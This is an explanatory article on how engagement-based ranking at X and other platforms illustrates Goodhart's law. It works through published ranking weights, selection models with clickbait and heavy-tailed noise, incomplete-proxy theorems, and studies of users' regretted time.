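# Goodhart's law in recommender systems: optimising clicks in place of quality

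## How a feed is ranked, and what Goodhart's law says

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from far more than anyone could look at. YouTube's home page, Facebook's Feed and the "For You" tab on X (Twitter until July 2023) are recommender systems. People want, roughly, posts and videos that are worth their time. No company can measure that directly for every item and every user, so the systems rely mostly on engagement, which is recorded behaviour towards an item, such as a click, watch time, a like, a reply or a share. Engagement is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the real goal.

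Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. People generally click on things that interest them, and a feed that orders posts by expected clicks relies heavily on that regularity. Clicks may then keep rising while the quality of what people see stops rising or falls. Whether that happens depends on what exactly a feed maximises, which is easiest to examine at X because it has published much of its code.

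### One request, step by step

When someone opens X, the system first gathers candidate posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blog post whose writer used an AI tool to trace a request through the published code, puts their number at a few thousand. Some come from accounts the viewer follows. A retrieval model finds others by comparing a numerical representation of the viewer, based partly on recent activity, with representations of posts.

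A ranking model then takes each candidate and estimates how likely this viewer is to like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. At no point does it estimate how good the post is. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this viewer will take a particular action on this post, and each w is the weight for that action. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, while the company chooses the weights. The total is the post's ranking score, which differs between viewers.

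X then lowers the scores of some posts. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one prolific account can't fill the screen. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. The system selects 50 posts, visibility checks remove some of them, and 35 reach the feed.

The viewer scrolls past most of these posts and reacts to a few, and the reactions become training data for later versions of the model. Because the data cover only posts that the system showed, they contain little evidence about the kinds of post the model ranks low. To compensate slightly, X can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, where some people will see it.

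In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the ranking system at Twitter (now X) a standard engagement predictor of the kind most major platforms use. TikTok's ranking predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it, according to December 2021 press reports cited in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

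### The weights X has published

Twitter released its code on 31 March 2023 but published the weights in a separate file, because staff change them too often to keep them with the rest of the code. Narayanan considered this file, the first engagement formula a major platform had made public, the most important part of the release. In the first version, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. Twitter soon revised the file, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

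A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, so one expected reply was worth 27 expected likes. In an example with invented probabilities, a friend's holiday photograph has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 0.2% chance of a reply, so its score is 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.087. A provocative remark about politics has a 2% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a retweet and a 1% chance of a reply, so its score is 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.135 = 0.150. The remark ranks above the photograph, although the viewer is five times as likely to like the photograph.

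These ratios don't show how much each action adds to a post's score, because the weights apply to predicted probabilities and replies are much rarer than likes. If a viewer is 27 times as likely to like a typical post as to reply to it, the two terms contribute equally, and the larger weight only makes up for the rarity of replies. X's penalty for a report is now 234 points, but it is multiplied by the viewer's predicted chance of reporting the post. If that chance is one in ten thousand, the post loses 0.0234 points, which an extra 4.7 percentage points on the chance of a like would make up. In some popular readings of the code, people missed this, divided 234 by the 0.5 points for a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

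A post's audience also doesn't grow in proportion to its score. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach, because a post's reach depends on which posts it competes with and how people respond to it.

X published new code several times in 2026. The releases replaced hand-designed features with a single transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, according to PPC Land's report on the January version, *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The numerical weights followed in August. The table compares them, as reported by Social Media Today, with the revised 2023 values; the older figure for reports comes from helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

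| Predicted action | 2023, revised | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | not in the formula | 20 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

A reply is thus worth 10 likes, down from 27, and copying a link, presumably to send it to someone elsewhere, is worth 40. The number of predictions has also grown. Milli and colleagues counted ten types of engagement in April 2023. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty in the current code, though other readers count around thirty. One addition is time spent looking at a post, which earns 0.004 points a second. Narayanan was glad to find no such term in 2023, because people can't help staring at things they would never choose to share.

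X's change to its reply predictor bears directly on Goodhart's law. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, posts meant to make readers angry. Angry replies had led the system to show more of these posts. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces his post, which says that X gave the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts. The boost in the code is smaller. When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 on their original posts, for a total of 20, or four times the usual weight. Bier also claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's writer saw no sign of that in his own feed. Bier's explanation of the cause is more credible than his claim of a decline, because a company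 gains nothing by admitting that its formula rewarded anger.

The weights keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's interpretation of a release from late 2026, Mick lists the weight of a like as 0.708. He also describes labels that would remove the reply points from posts that fish for replies. Nobody outside X seems to have confirmed yet that the labels affect ranking.

### The company is an optimiser too

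The company chooses the formula's weights largely by A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a system on different users. Suppose an engineer proposes cutting the reply weight from 13.5 to 5. The company applies the new weight to a random 1% of users, waits a couple of weeks, and checks whether those users spent more time on the app and came back more often than everyone else. It keeps the change if these numbers went up and drops it if they went down. Over hundreds of such tests, the feed drifts towards whatever raises the test metrics, even if nobody intends or understands the result.

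So optimisation happens at two levels, each with its own proxy. Software picks the posts with the highest scores, and the company picks the scoring rule with the best test results. The company's metrics can correct a bad score. For example, a feed full of bait might win clicks today but lose users by next month, and a test that measures retention (whether users come back over weeks or months) would catch this. Before their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues predicted that, because platforms test for retention, the engagement-based feed would leave people happier and less angry than a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. The data supported their other four hypotheses but not this one. Readers reported more happiness with the engagement-based feed, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

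A two-week test of a ranking change won't reveal a harm that takes a year to appear. It also can't show how authors will adapt once the change reaches everyone, because users in the test see posts that authors wrote for the old ranking.

### Why behaviour displaced ratings

The obvious alternative is to ask people what they thought of an item, which early recommender systems often did. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. The company released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by some 480,000 customers, which covered only about 1% of the possible pairs of customer and film. Stars also carried less information than their five levels suggest. YouTube reported in 2009 that the great majority of its ratings were five stars, and it replaced the stars with thumbs up and down the following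 year.

Unlike explicit feedback, behavioural data come from every item on the screen, including the ones people ignore. They arrive within seconds, so a system can learn about a video uploaded that morning, and viewers produce them without any extra effort. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) explained that they trained on what people watched because those data were abundant, while explicit feedback was far too sparse for videos with small audiences.

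The drawback of clicks is that the system has to infer what people wanted from what they did. A star rating, for all its faults, is a direct answer to a question about the film. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, and one that people report when asked a stated preference. Companies have lately begun collecting more stated preferences again. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announced that Facebook users can now type what they want to see more or less of, to supplement the likes, comments, viewing and "thousands of other signals" from which the ranking already infers their interests.

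### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote the 1975 paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*. Economists had found a stable relation between interest rates and the amount of money people held, but it broke down after the authorities began to rely on it. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The version most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is punchier but probably too strong, because a measure can get worse when it becomes a target and still be better than the alternatives. A feed ordered by engagement, for example, may well be better than one in random order.

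The American psychologist Donald Campbell set out Campbell's law in the 1970s, when writing about the evaluation of social programmes. He argued that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His usual example was school test scores, where teaching to the test spoils both the teaching and the test. The corresponding claim about a feed is that ranking posts by replies changes what people write and makes replies a worse guide to what is good.

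These statements leave open how the breakdown happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus unrelated noise, so selecting for high values of the proxy also selects for noise. An article may have a high click rate because it is good or because its photograph happens to be striking, so the articles at the top of the ranking will have more than their share of striking photographs. They will tend to be worse than their click rates suggest.

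In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over ordinary values may fail at extreme ones, where nobody had data. Someone who watches ten minutes of a video probably likes it more than someone who leaves after ten seconds, but six hours of continuous watching may mean the viewer has fallen asleep with autoplay on.

The causal variant arises when the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, friendship leads people both to comment more on close friends' posts and to value those posts more. A platform can get more comments by placing a prompt under every post, but this doesn't create the close friendships that make people value the posts.

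In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, people who know what the proxy is have a reason to produce it for their own ends, as when a page owner asks everyone to "comment YES if you agree".

Several of these can operate at once, and a drop in quality isn't enough to identify which ones. Better prediction won't remove any of them. A ranking model can be wrong about whether someone will click, and a click can be a poor sign that the item was worth seeing. More data and larger models reduce the prediction error but don't make clicks a better sign of worth. They also make it easier to find items that people will click on but that aren't worth seeing.

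### What critics mean by quality

Applying Goodhart's law requires a goal that the proxy can diverge from, and critics of feeds have more than one in mind. Here, "quality" means how far the person shown an item would, on reflection, judge it worth their time. This standard is personal and doesn't depend on subject matter, so twenty minutes of videos about restoring old tools can easily meet it.

Accuracy is a different standard, because a false story can delight a reader who may never find out that it was false. When X announced in October 2026 that it would predict reading time better, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* pointed out that a heated argument can hold attention as well as a useful explanation does, and that time spent doesn't show whether a post is accurate or balanced. Public benefit is another standard, since it includes effects on people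 who never saw the post. A notice about a local planning meeting may bore everyone who reads it and still be good for the town. Journalists and editors often use "quality" to mean the craft and effort that went into a piece, which readers may or may not care about.

These standards can conflict in a single feed. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown, and built a feed from these stated preferences. It contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents than Twitter's own ranking did. It also seemed to contain more posts that agreed with the reader's existing views, which is better by the reader's own standard but possibly worse for public debate.

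## Why picking the most clickable items can lower quality

Picking the most clickable items can lower quality even if no creator adapts to the ranking and no viewer's taste changes. This is easiest to check in an invented catalogue, where every item has a known quality.

### Quality plus luck

Suppose a catalogue contains 1,000 items, and each item's click score C is its quality Q plus noise N, where noise is everything else that attracts clicks, such as a striking photograph. Quality and noise are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An item of quality 0 is average, and about one item in 44 has a quality above 2.

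The variances of independent quantities add up, so C has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest click score averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Because quality and noise have identical distributions, each supplies half of any given total on average:

E[Q | C] = C/2

The item with the highest click score therefore has an expected quality of about 2.3. This is lower than its score suggests, but still better than roughly 99% of the catalogue. Ranking by quality, if that were possible, would find an item of quality 3.2. With 10,000 items, the top score averages 5.4 and the expected quality of that item rises to 2.7, so the viewer is better off even though the gap between score and quality is larger.

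Smith and Winkler (2006) named this kind of disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their worth have standard normal errors. The highest estimate averages 0.85. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest one means picking the one with the most favourable error. The effect shrinks when the true values lie further apart, because real differences then have more influence on which option is picked. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction to their figures.

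*Calibration Matters* (2022) derives a similar bias for systems that recommend advertisements and reduces it by shrinking predictions towards the average. In the invented catalogue, the right correction is to halve every score. This removes the bias from the forecasts but leaves the items in the same order, so viewers see the same feed. Shrinking changes the order only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, an item with a score of 4 and a noise variance of 3 has an expected quality of 1, so it should rank below an item with a score of 3 and a noise variance of 1, which has an expected quality of 1.5.

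### Adding ten bait items

Clickbait now replaces ten of the 1,000 items. Its titles or images attract clicks, but its content disappoints the people who click. Each clickbait item has a quality of −2, and the click scores of these ten items average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The other 990 items are unchanged.

Clicks still look like a decent guide to quality. Over the whole catalogue:

- The mean quality is 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02, and the mean click score is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05.
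- The variance of quality is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 − 0.02² ≈ 1.03.
- The variance of the click score is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (25 + 1) − 0.05² ≈ 2.24.
- The covariance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2 × 5) + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.89.

The correlation is 0.89 / √(1.03 × 2.24) ≈ 0.59, down from 0.71 before the bait arrived. An analyst who checked the proxy against a random sample of items would probably find it acceptable.

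To find what reaches the top ten, look for the click score that ten items exceed on average, which is about 4.1. Some 82% of the bait scores higher than that, or 8.2 items. Only 0.19% of the ordinary items do, or 1.9 items, and these have an average score of 4.5 and so an average quality of 2.25. The mean quality of the top ten is then

(8.2 × (−2) + 1.9 × 2.25) / 10 ≈ −1.2

A random ten would have averaged about zero. The table shows how quality changes as the cut gets stricter.

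| Items kept, by click score | Mean quality without bait | Bait items among those kept | Mean quality with bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 8.2 | −1.2 |

Selecting by clicks improves the feed until about 100 items are left, then makes it worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, which means pushing a proxy past the point where the true objective begins to fall. As the selection narrows, ordinary items drop out first while the number of bait items hardly changes, so bait makes up more of what remains.

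A larger catalogue no longer helps either. In a catalogue of 10,000 items that is still 1% bait, nearly all of the ten most clickable items are bait.

The correlation gave no warning because it mostly describes the 990 ordinary items, while viewers see the top of the ranking. For normal distributions it would have been enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied a proxy that equals the goal plus an error, where the two may be correlated. Write a for the variance of quality, b for the variance of the error and c for the covariance between them. When the two are jointly normal, the expected quality of items scoring above a high threshold m is roughly

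m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The numerator a + c is the covariance between quality and the click score, so if it is positive, raising the threshold always raises quality. A few bait items are enough to break this rule, because clicks and quality are then related differently among the items with the highest click scores than among the rest.

### When the noise has a heavy tail

Hard selection can also stop improving quality, even without clickbait, if the noise occasionally takes enormous values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a standard example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is mainly about training language models, but two of its theorems cover selection of any kind. They define the proxy as V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and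 describe what happens to V among items whose proxy is at least t, as t grows.

In the first theorem V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean. The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is nearly always because one of them is very large. The tail of V must also be thinner than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Under these conditions

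E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

The items with the very highest scores are, on average, no better than items picked at random. The other theorem covers errors whose tails shrink faster than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution do. In that case, if V has no upper bound, its expected value among the selected items grows without limit.

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa's blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the result of selecting for a high total of quality and error depends on how the error is distributed. When both are normally distributed, extreme values of either are very rare. Fewer than 1% of draws that are at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. A high total therefore most likely comes from fairly high values of both. When the error is heavy-tailed, a high total most likely comes from a single huge error and ordinary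 quality.

For example, quality could still be standard normal while the noise is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x³. Items scoring above 3 (about a tenth of the catalogue) then have an average quality of 1.3. The average falls to 0.8 for items scoring above 5 (about the top 1%), 0.3 above 10 (about the top 0.1%), and 0.1 above 30, which is barely better than a random item.

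El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same rise and fall when quality was spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise followed a power law (a heavy-tailed distribution like the one just used). Exponential noise produced a plateau instead, where selecting harder neither helped nor hurt. They also calculated that, under heavy-tailed noise, if a proxy correlates with the goal at 0.9, one can safely keep no fewer than the top 49% of candidates. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

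Those thresholds are probably too pessimistic for a feed. They depend on quality having a ceiling, so that a superb item can't outscore a lucky one. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave quality a power-law tail too, but a thinner one than the noise had, the harm appeared only when they kept about one candidate in four million. When quality had the thicker tail, the proxy became almost perfect at the top. If a few videos are worth far more to a viewer than the rest, hard selection may be a good way to find them.

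An exercise in the blog post shows that selecting on a proxy with independent error never does worse than picking at random, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for that case. The bait catalogue did much worse than random because all the bait was bad, which meant the errors weren't independent of quality.

### Errors that favour poor items

A reviewer of the blog post objected to assuming independence, because people choose a proxy that works in ordinary circumstances, and elsewhere it may be unrelated to the goal or even opposed to it. This objection seems right for feeds. People usually write misleading titles because the content wouldn't attract the click by itself.

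It isn't enough for the errors to average out. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where quality follows a standard normal distribution and only items with quality between −1 and 1 have any error. The errors have a mean of zero and a variance of 4, so the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and their tails are light. But the highest scores go to middling items with large errors, because the best items get no boost. The paper gives 0 as the limit of expected quality as selection gets stricter. The limit should be 1, because the better middling items need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score, but either way quality stops improving.

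El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which errors have a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but a thicker tail for worse items. Expected quality then falls without limit as selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied a model where large errors tend to go with low quality. Quality fell to its minimum, and it fell faster when the errors had a lighter tail. So when error and quality are linked, the shape of the tail alone doesn't determine whether stricter selection lowers quality.

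El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a small recommender system. Its user gradually comes to want whatever the system has been showing, and the developers' test underestimates how strongly this happens. Across 100,000 versions of the system, test score and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, yet the version with the best test score delivered a true satisfaction of only 986, while the highest was 56,539. The simulation selects among ranking rules, as a company does when it runs A/B tests, so the danger isn't limited to picking posts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, which is fair, since they chose how large the test's error would be.

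### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

So far the ranking has only chosen among fixed items. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that can shift resources between the things people care about. The world has L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them, but a shared constraint limits how high the attributes can go together. The designer can put only some of the attributes into the proxy, and the system then raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

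One model describes a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue A, quality of engagement B, diversity of content D and community well-being W. Utility is A + B + D + W. Attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires that A² + B² + D² + W² be at most 100. The proxy is A + B, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is even harder.

Suppose the feed starts with A = B = 3 and D = W = 5. The squares add up to 68, which is below the limit, and utility is 16. The system can raise A and B to 5 without lowering D or W, which lifts utility to 20, the highest possible. But the system can raise the proxy further by taking resources away from D and W. The proxy reaches its maximum at A = B ≈ 7.1 and D = W = 0, where utility is 14.1, lower than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's runs, every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually left utility below its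 starting point.

Two proven general results describe what happens when a system optimises an incomplete proxy for utility. First, if the system settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. Second, the main theorem gives the conditions under which optimising the proxy will eventually push utility to or below any given level.

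The theorem requires that a big enough change in any direction be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact.) This is plausible when each further unit of revenue adds less utility for the resources it takes. The theorem also requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the numerical example, D and W stop at zero, so utility can't drop below 14.1. Finally, the theorem assumes that nobody changes the proxy and that the system optimises it fully.

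Leaving attributes out of the proxy causes a loss when the system can raise the proxy by reducing those attributes. Suppose the system has the same proxy and the same starting point, but can't change D and W. It raises A and B to 5 and stops at a utility of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved more generally that if the omitted attributes stay constant, every gain in a suitably built proxy is a gain in utility.

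In a feed, it is easy to see what is given up for clicks, because each post takes a place that another post could have had. X's penalty for repeated posts by one author protects variety, roughly as fixing D protects diversity. But the penalty protects only variety, and nobody can list everything a feed should hold constant.

### How far real feeds fit the assumptions

Every result about limits is weaker for real catalogues because they are finite. X's ranking score is built from probabilities, so neither the score nor its error can be infinite. Kwa and colleagues accept that a finite set of items can't technically be heavy-tailed, but they treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. Majka and El-Mhamdi would like someone to measure how common heavy tails are in practice.

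Results that hold only in the limit can also be falsely reassuring. The bait catalogue contains only normal distributions, and if its scores had no upper bound, ordinary items would outnumber bait again above a click score of about 16. But an ordinary item would reach that score less than once in 10²⁸ draws, so the top ten in any catalogue that could exist would still be full of bait.

Real feeds select hard enough for this to matter. If X picks its 50 posts from 3,000 candidates, it keeps the top 1.7%, which falls between the last two rows of the table, and many of those candidates have already passed an earlier selection. Outsiders don't know how much bait there is or how big its advantage in clicks is, and both matter a great deal. If the ten bait items had click scores averaging 3 instead of 5, only about three would reach the top ten, and the mean quality of the top ten would be 0.7.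 At an average of 2, about one bait item would get through and the mean would be 1.5, so a filter can prevent most of the loss in quality without catching all the bait.

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (2018), discussed posts that come close to breaking the site's rules in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*. According to Packt Hub's account, wherever Facebook drew the line, people engaged more on average with posts near it, even though they didn't like them. Facebook decided to use a filter of this kind, showing such posts to fewer people the closer they came to the line. This is a company's description of its own research, but it is close to a direct observation of errors that favour disliked content.

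Feeds also combine several signals, which helps when the signals' errors are independent. With four such signals, the top-ranked of 1,000 ordinary items has an expected quality of 2.9, up from 2.3 with one. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining proxies for this reason. But if bait scores equally well on all four, because the same outrageous post gets clicks, replies, shares and viewing time, averaging them makes the top ten worse. Averaging reduces the noise that had put a few good items above the bait, so the number of bait items rises from about eight to at least nine. A signal on which bait scores badly would therefore help more than several on which it scores well.

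The assumption that the proxy stays fixed also fails, because X keeps changing its weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that regular updates can keep utility rising if each new proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most, the system moves slowly between updates, and it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. A company that sets its weights by what raises engagement is not following this method, because it does not check which omitted attributes have become scarce.

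Noise that affects good and bad items alike mostly disappoints viewers, who can correct for it by expecting less of the top item. Very heavy-tailed noise can make the selection useless, but the feed is still no worse than a random one. Quality is likely to fall below that of a random feed when poor items have a systematic advantage in engagement, the feed shows only the highest-scoring items, and no other signal counts against the poor ones.

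There is evidence that feeds sometimes meet these conditions, and some evidence that they don't overall. An interviewee in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement* called the trade-off between engagement and quality a known problem at the companies. But Cunningham points out in *Ranking by Engagement* that users whose feeds rank by predicted engagement keep coming back more than users with chronological feeds. That would be surprising if most of what they saw were as bad as the top ten in the bait catalogue, although people may return to things they wouldn't, on reflection, call worth their time.

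## What a click reveals about what a person wants

Much of the noise in clicks, meaning everything besides quality that attracts them, comes from the person who clicks. The invented catalogue treated all of it as belonging to the item. A headline that hides a celebrity's name gets clicks from people who want only the name. People reply to a post to say it is idiotic. They open an app in a lift out of habit, and at midnight they watch one more video an hour after deciding to stop. The logs record all of these actions accurately, so better prediction wouldn't remove this noise.

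Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, make the same point about algorithms in general. They argue that the technology works well but goes wrong when psychological biases affect the behaviour it learns from.

In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues use the term "inversion problem" for cases where the real goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so someone has to infer that state from behaviour. Recommender systems have this problem when they use clicks to infer what people want. A program that learns from radiologists' diagnoses has it too, because a hospital wants the doctors' considered judgement, but tired doctors make mistakes.

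*The Inversion Problem* also describes a "smart" pantry that watches what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen to match. The maker sells it like any other appliance, so the company has no obvious reason to want anyone to overeat. But if the owner finishes a packet of biscuits every night while trying to give them up, a pantry that predicts eating perfectly will order more biscuits. More data about the biscuits won't fix this, because the pantry needs some theory of how what people eat can differ from what they want. The paper therefore calls for tools from behavioural science as well as computing.

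### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the user as an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. Only the reflective self's gains and losses count as the user's utility. The company in the model earns nothing from keeping people online. It wants to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

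The user sees one item after another, and four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after the quality that makes people reach for another crisp.

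If an item hooks the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue, and stops once it has had enough. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time it expects to lose.

A session therefore begins with items the user wants, of which there are 1/(1 − q) on average. Each has a net value of v − W. Then come items the user watches only because the impulsive self keeps going. There are p/(1 − p) of these on average, and each wastes time worth W. Adding the parts gives

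expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is below zero, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

For example, let W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.5, so the user wants two items on average. The company then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Utility per session |
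|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

The company sees only the middle column, so each step up to 0.8 looks like an improvement. At 0.8, the session is three times its original length and no better for the user than not opening the app. After one more step, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

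The example also bears on Cunningham's observation that people keep coming back to feeds ranked by engagement. In the model, coming back means only that a visit beats the alternatives. Users with better alternatives leave sooner, so a company that measures retention would get some warning. For instance, a user with W = 1.5 quits when p passes two thirds. By that point, the user with W = 1 has already lost half the original utility but still visits.

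A feed can benefit from some moreish content, because content that hooks people is often more enjoyable too. Suppose that each item's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 3 + p. Utility then climbs from 4 to a peak of about 4.2 at p ≈ 0.29, where sessions average 2.4 items. The longest sessions, of about 7.7 items, come at p ≈ 0.85, where utility has fallen to zero. This is overoptimisation again, but the excess comes from the viewer's impulses instead of from bait in the catalogue.

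Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the best available content, it must be more moreish, or hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second case can occur without an impulsive self. For example, a series of instructional videos with q = 0.8, v = 1.5 and p = 0 gives five items and a utility of 2.5, while a short guide with q = 0.5 and v = 3 gives two items and a utility of 4. Someone who watches the whole series is behaving sensibly, because each part is worth watching if nobody has offered the short guide.

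They also proved that if nothing in the catalogue is very moreish and every item has roughly the same value, choosing the most engaging content gives users nearly the highest utility they could have. A longer session then mostly means that the person wanted more. The company can't tell from session lengths whether these conditions hold. It could ask people how long they had meant to stay, since the extra time indicates p. Eliminating regretted time would be a poor target, though, because it would also be met if people never opened the app.

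The model shows that engagement and utility can diverge, but it contains no data on how often they do. It also assumes that past use doesn't change what people want later, which is wrong if scrolling is a habit.

### How much time people would rather not spend

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured both temptation and habit in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and used an app to track their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They ran two randomised treatments.

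People in the bonus treatment received $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made people want them less, as one would expect of a habit.

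The limit treatment offered no money but let people set a daily limit for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and most people couldn't lift them on the spot. Someone whose behaviour already matched their wishes would have no use for these limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

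Allcott and colleagues then combined the two treatments to estimate how much use comes from self-control problems, meaning use beyond what people would have chosen for themselves in advance. Each dollar an hour of bonus changed use by about 22 minutes a day. The limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks, so temptation has the same effect as a subsidy of about $1.09 an hour. Habit adds to this effect. They estimate that an extra minute a day for three weeks adds a third of a minute a day over the next three weeks and a tenth over the three after that. If the extra use continues indefinitely, these additions compound and roughly double the total to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of participants' average of 153 minutes.

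About half of the 48 minutes is therefore an extrapolation. The model implies that the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, as Allcott and colleagues point out. Most of their alternative assumptions gave figures above 31%, and so did adjusting the sample to resemble the American population. Even so, the 16% they observed directly is the safer estimate. It may also be higher than an ordinary limit feature would achieve, because people set their limits with guidance from the surveys on matching them to their ideal use.

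The participants also differ from the far-sighted user in the two-selves model. The control group repeatedly underestimated its future use by about 4%, and Allcott and colleagues infer that people underestimate temptation by a quarter. Someone who makes this mistake may keep opening an app even when the visits leave them worse off, so retention is a weaker safeguard than the model suggests.

These results concern how long people stay, including time in web browsers. They don't show that a feed picks the wrong posts. Showing that requires comparing particular posts with what people wanted to see.

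### Quick choices and careful ones

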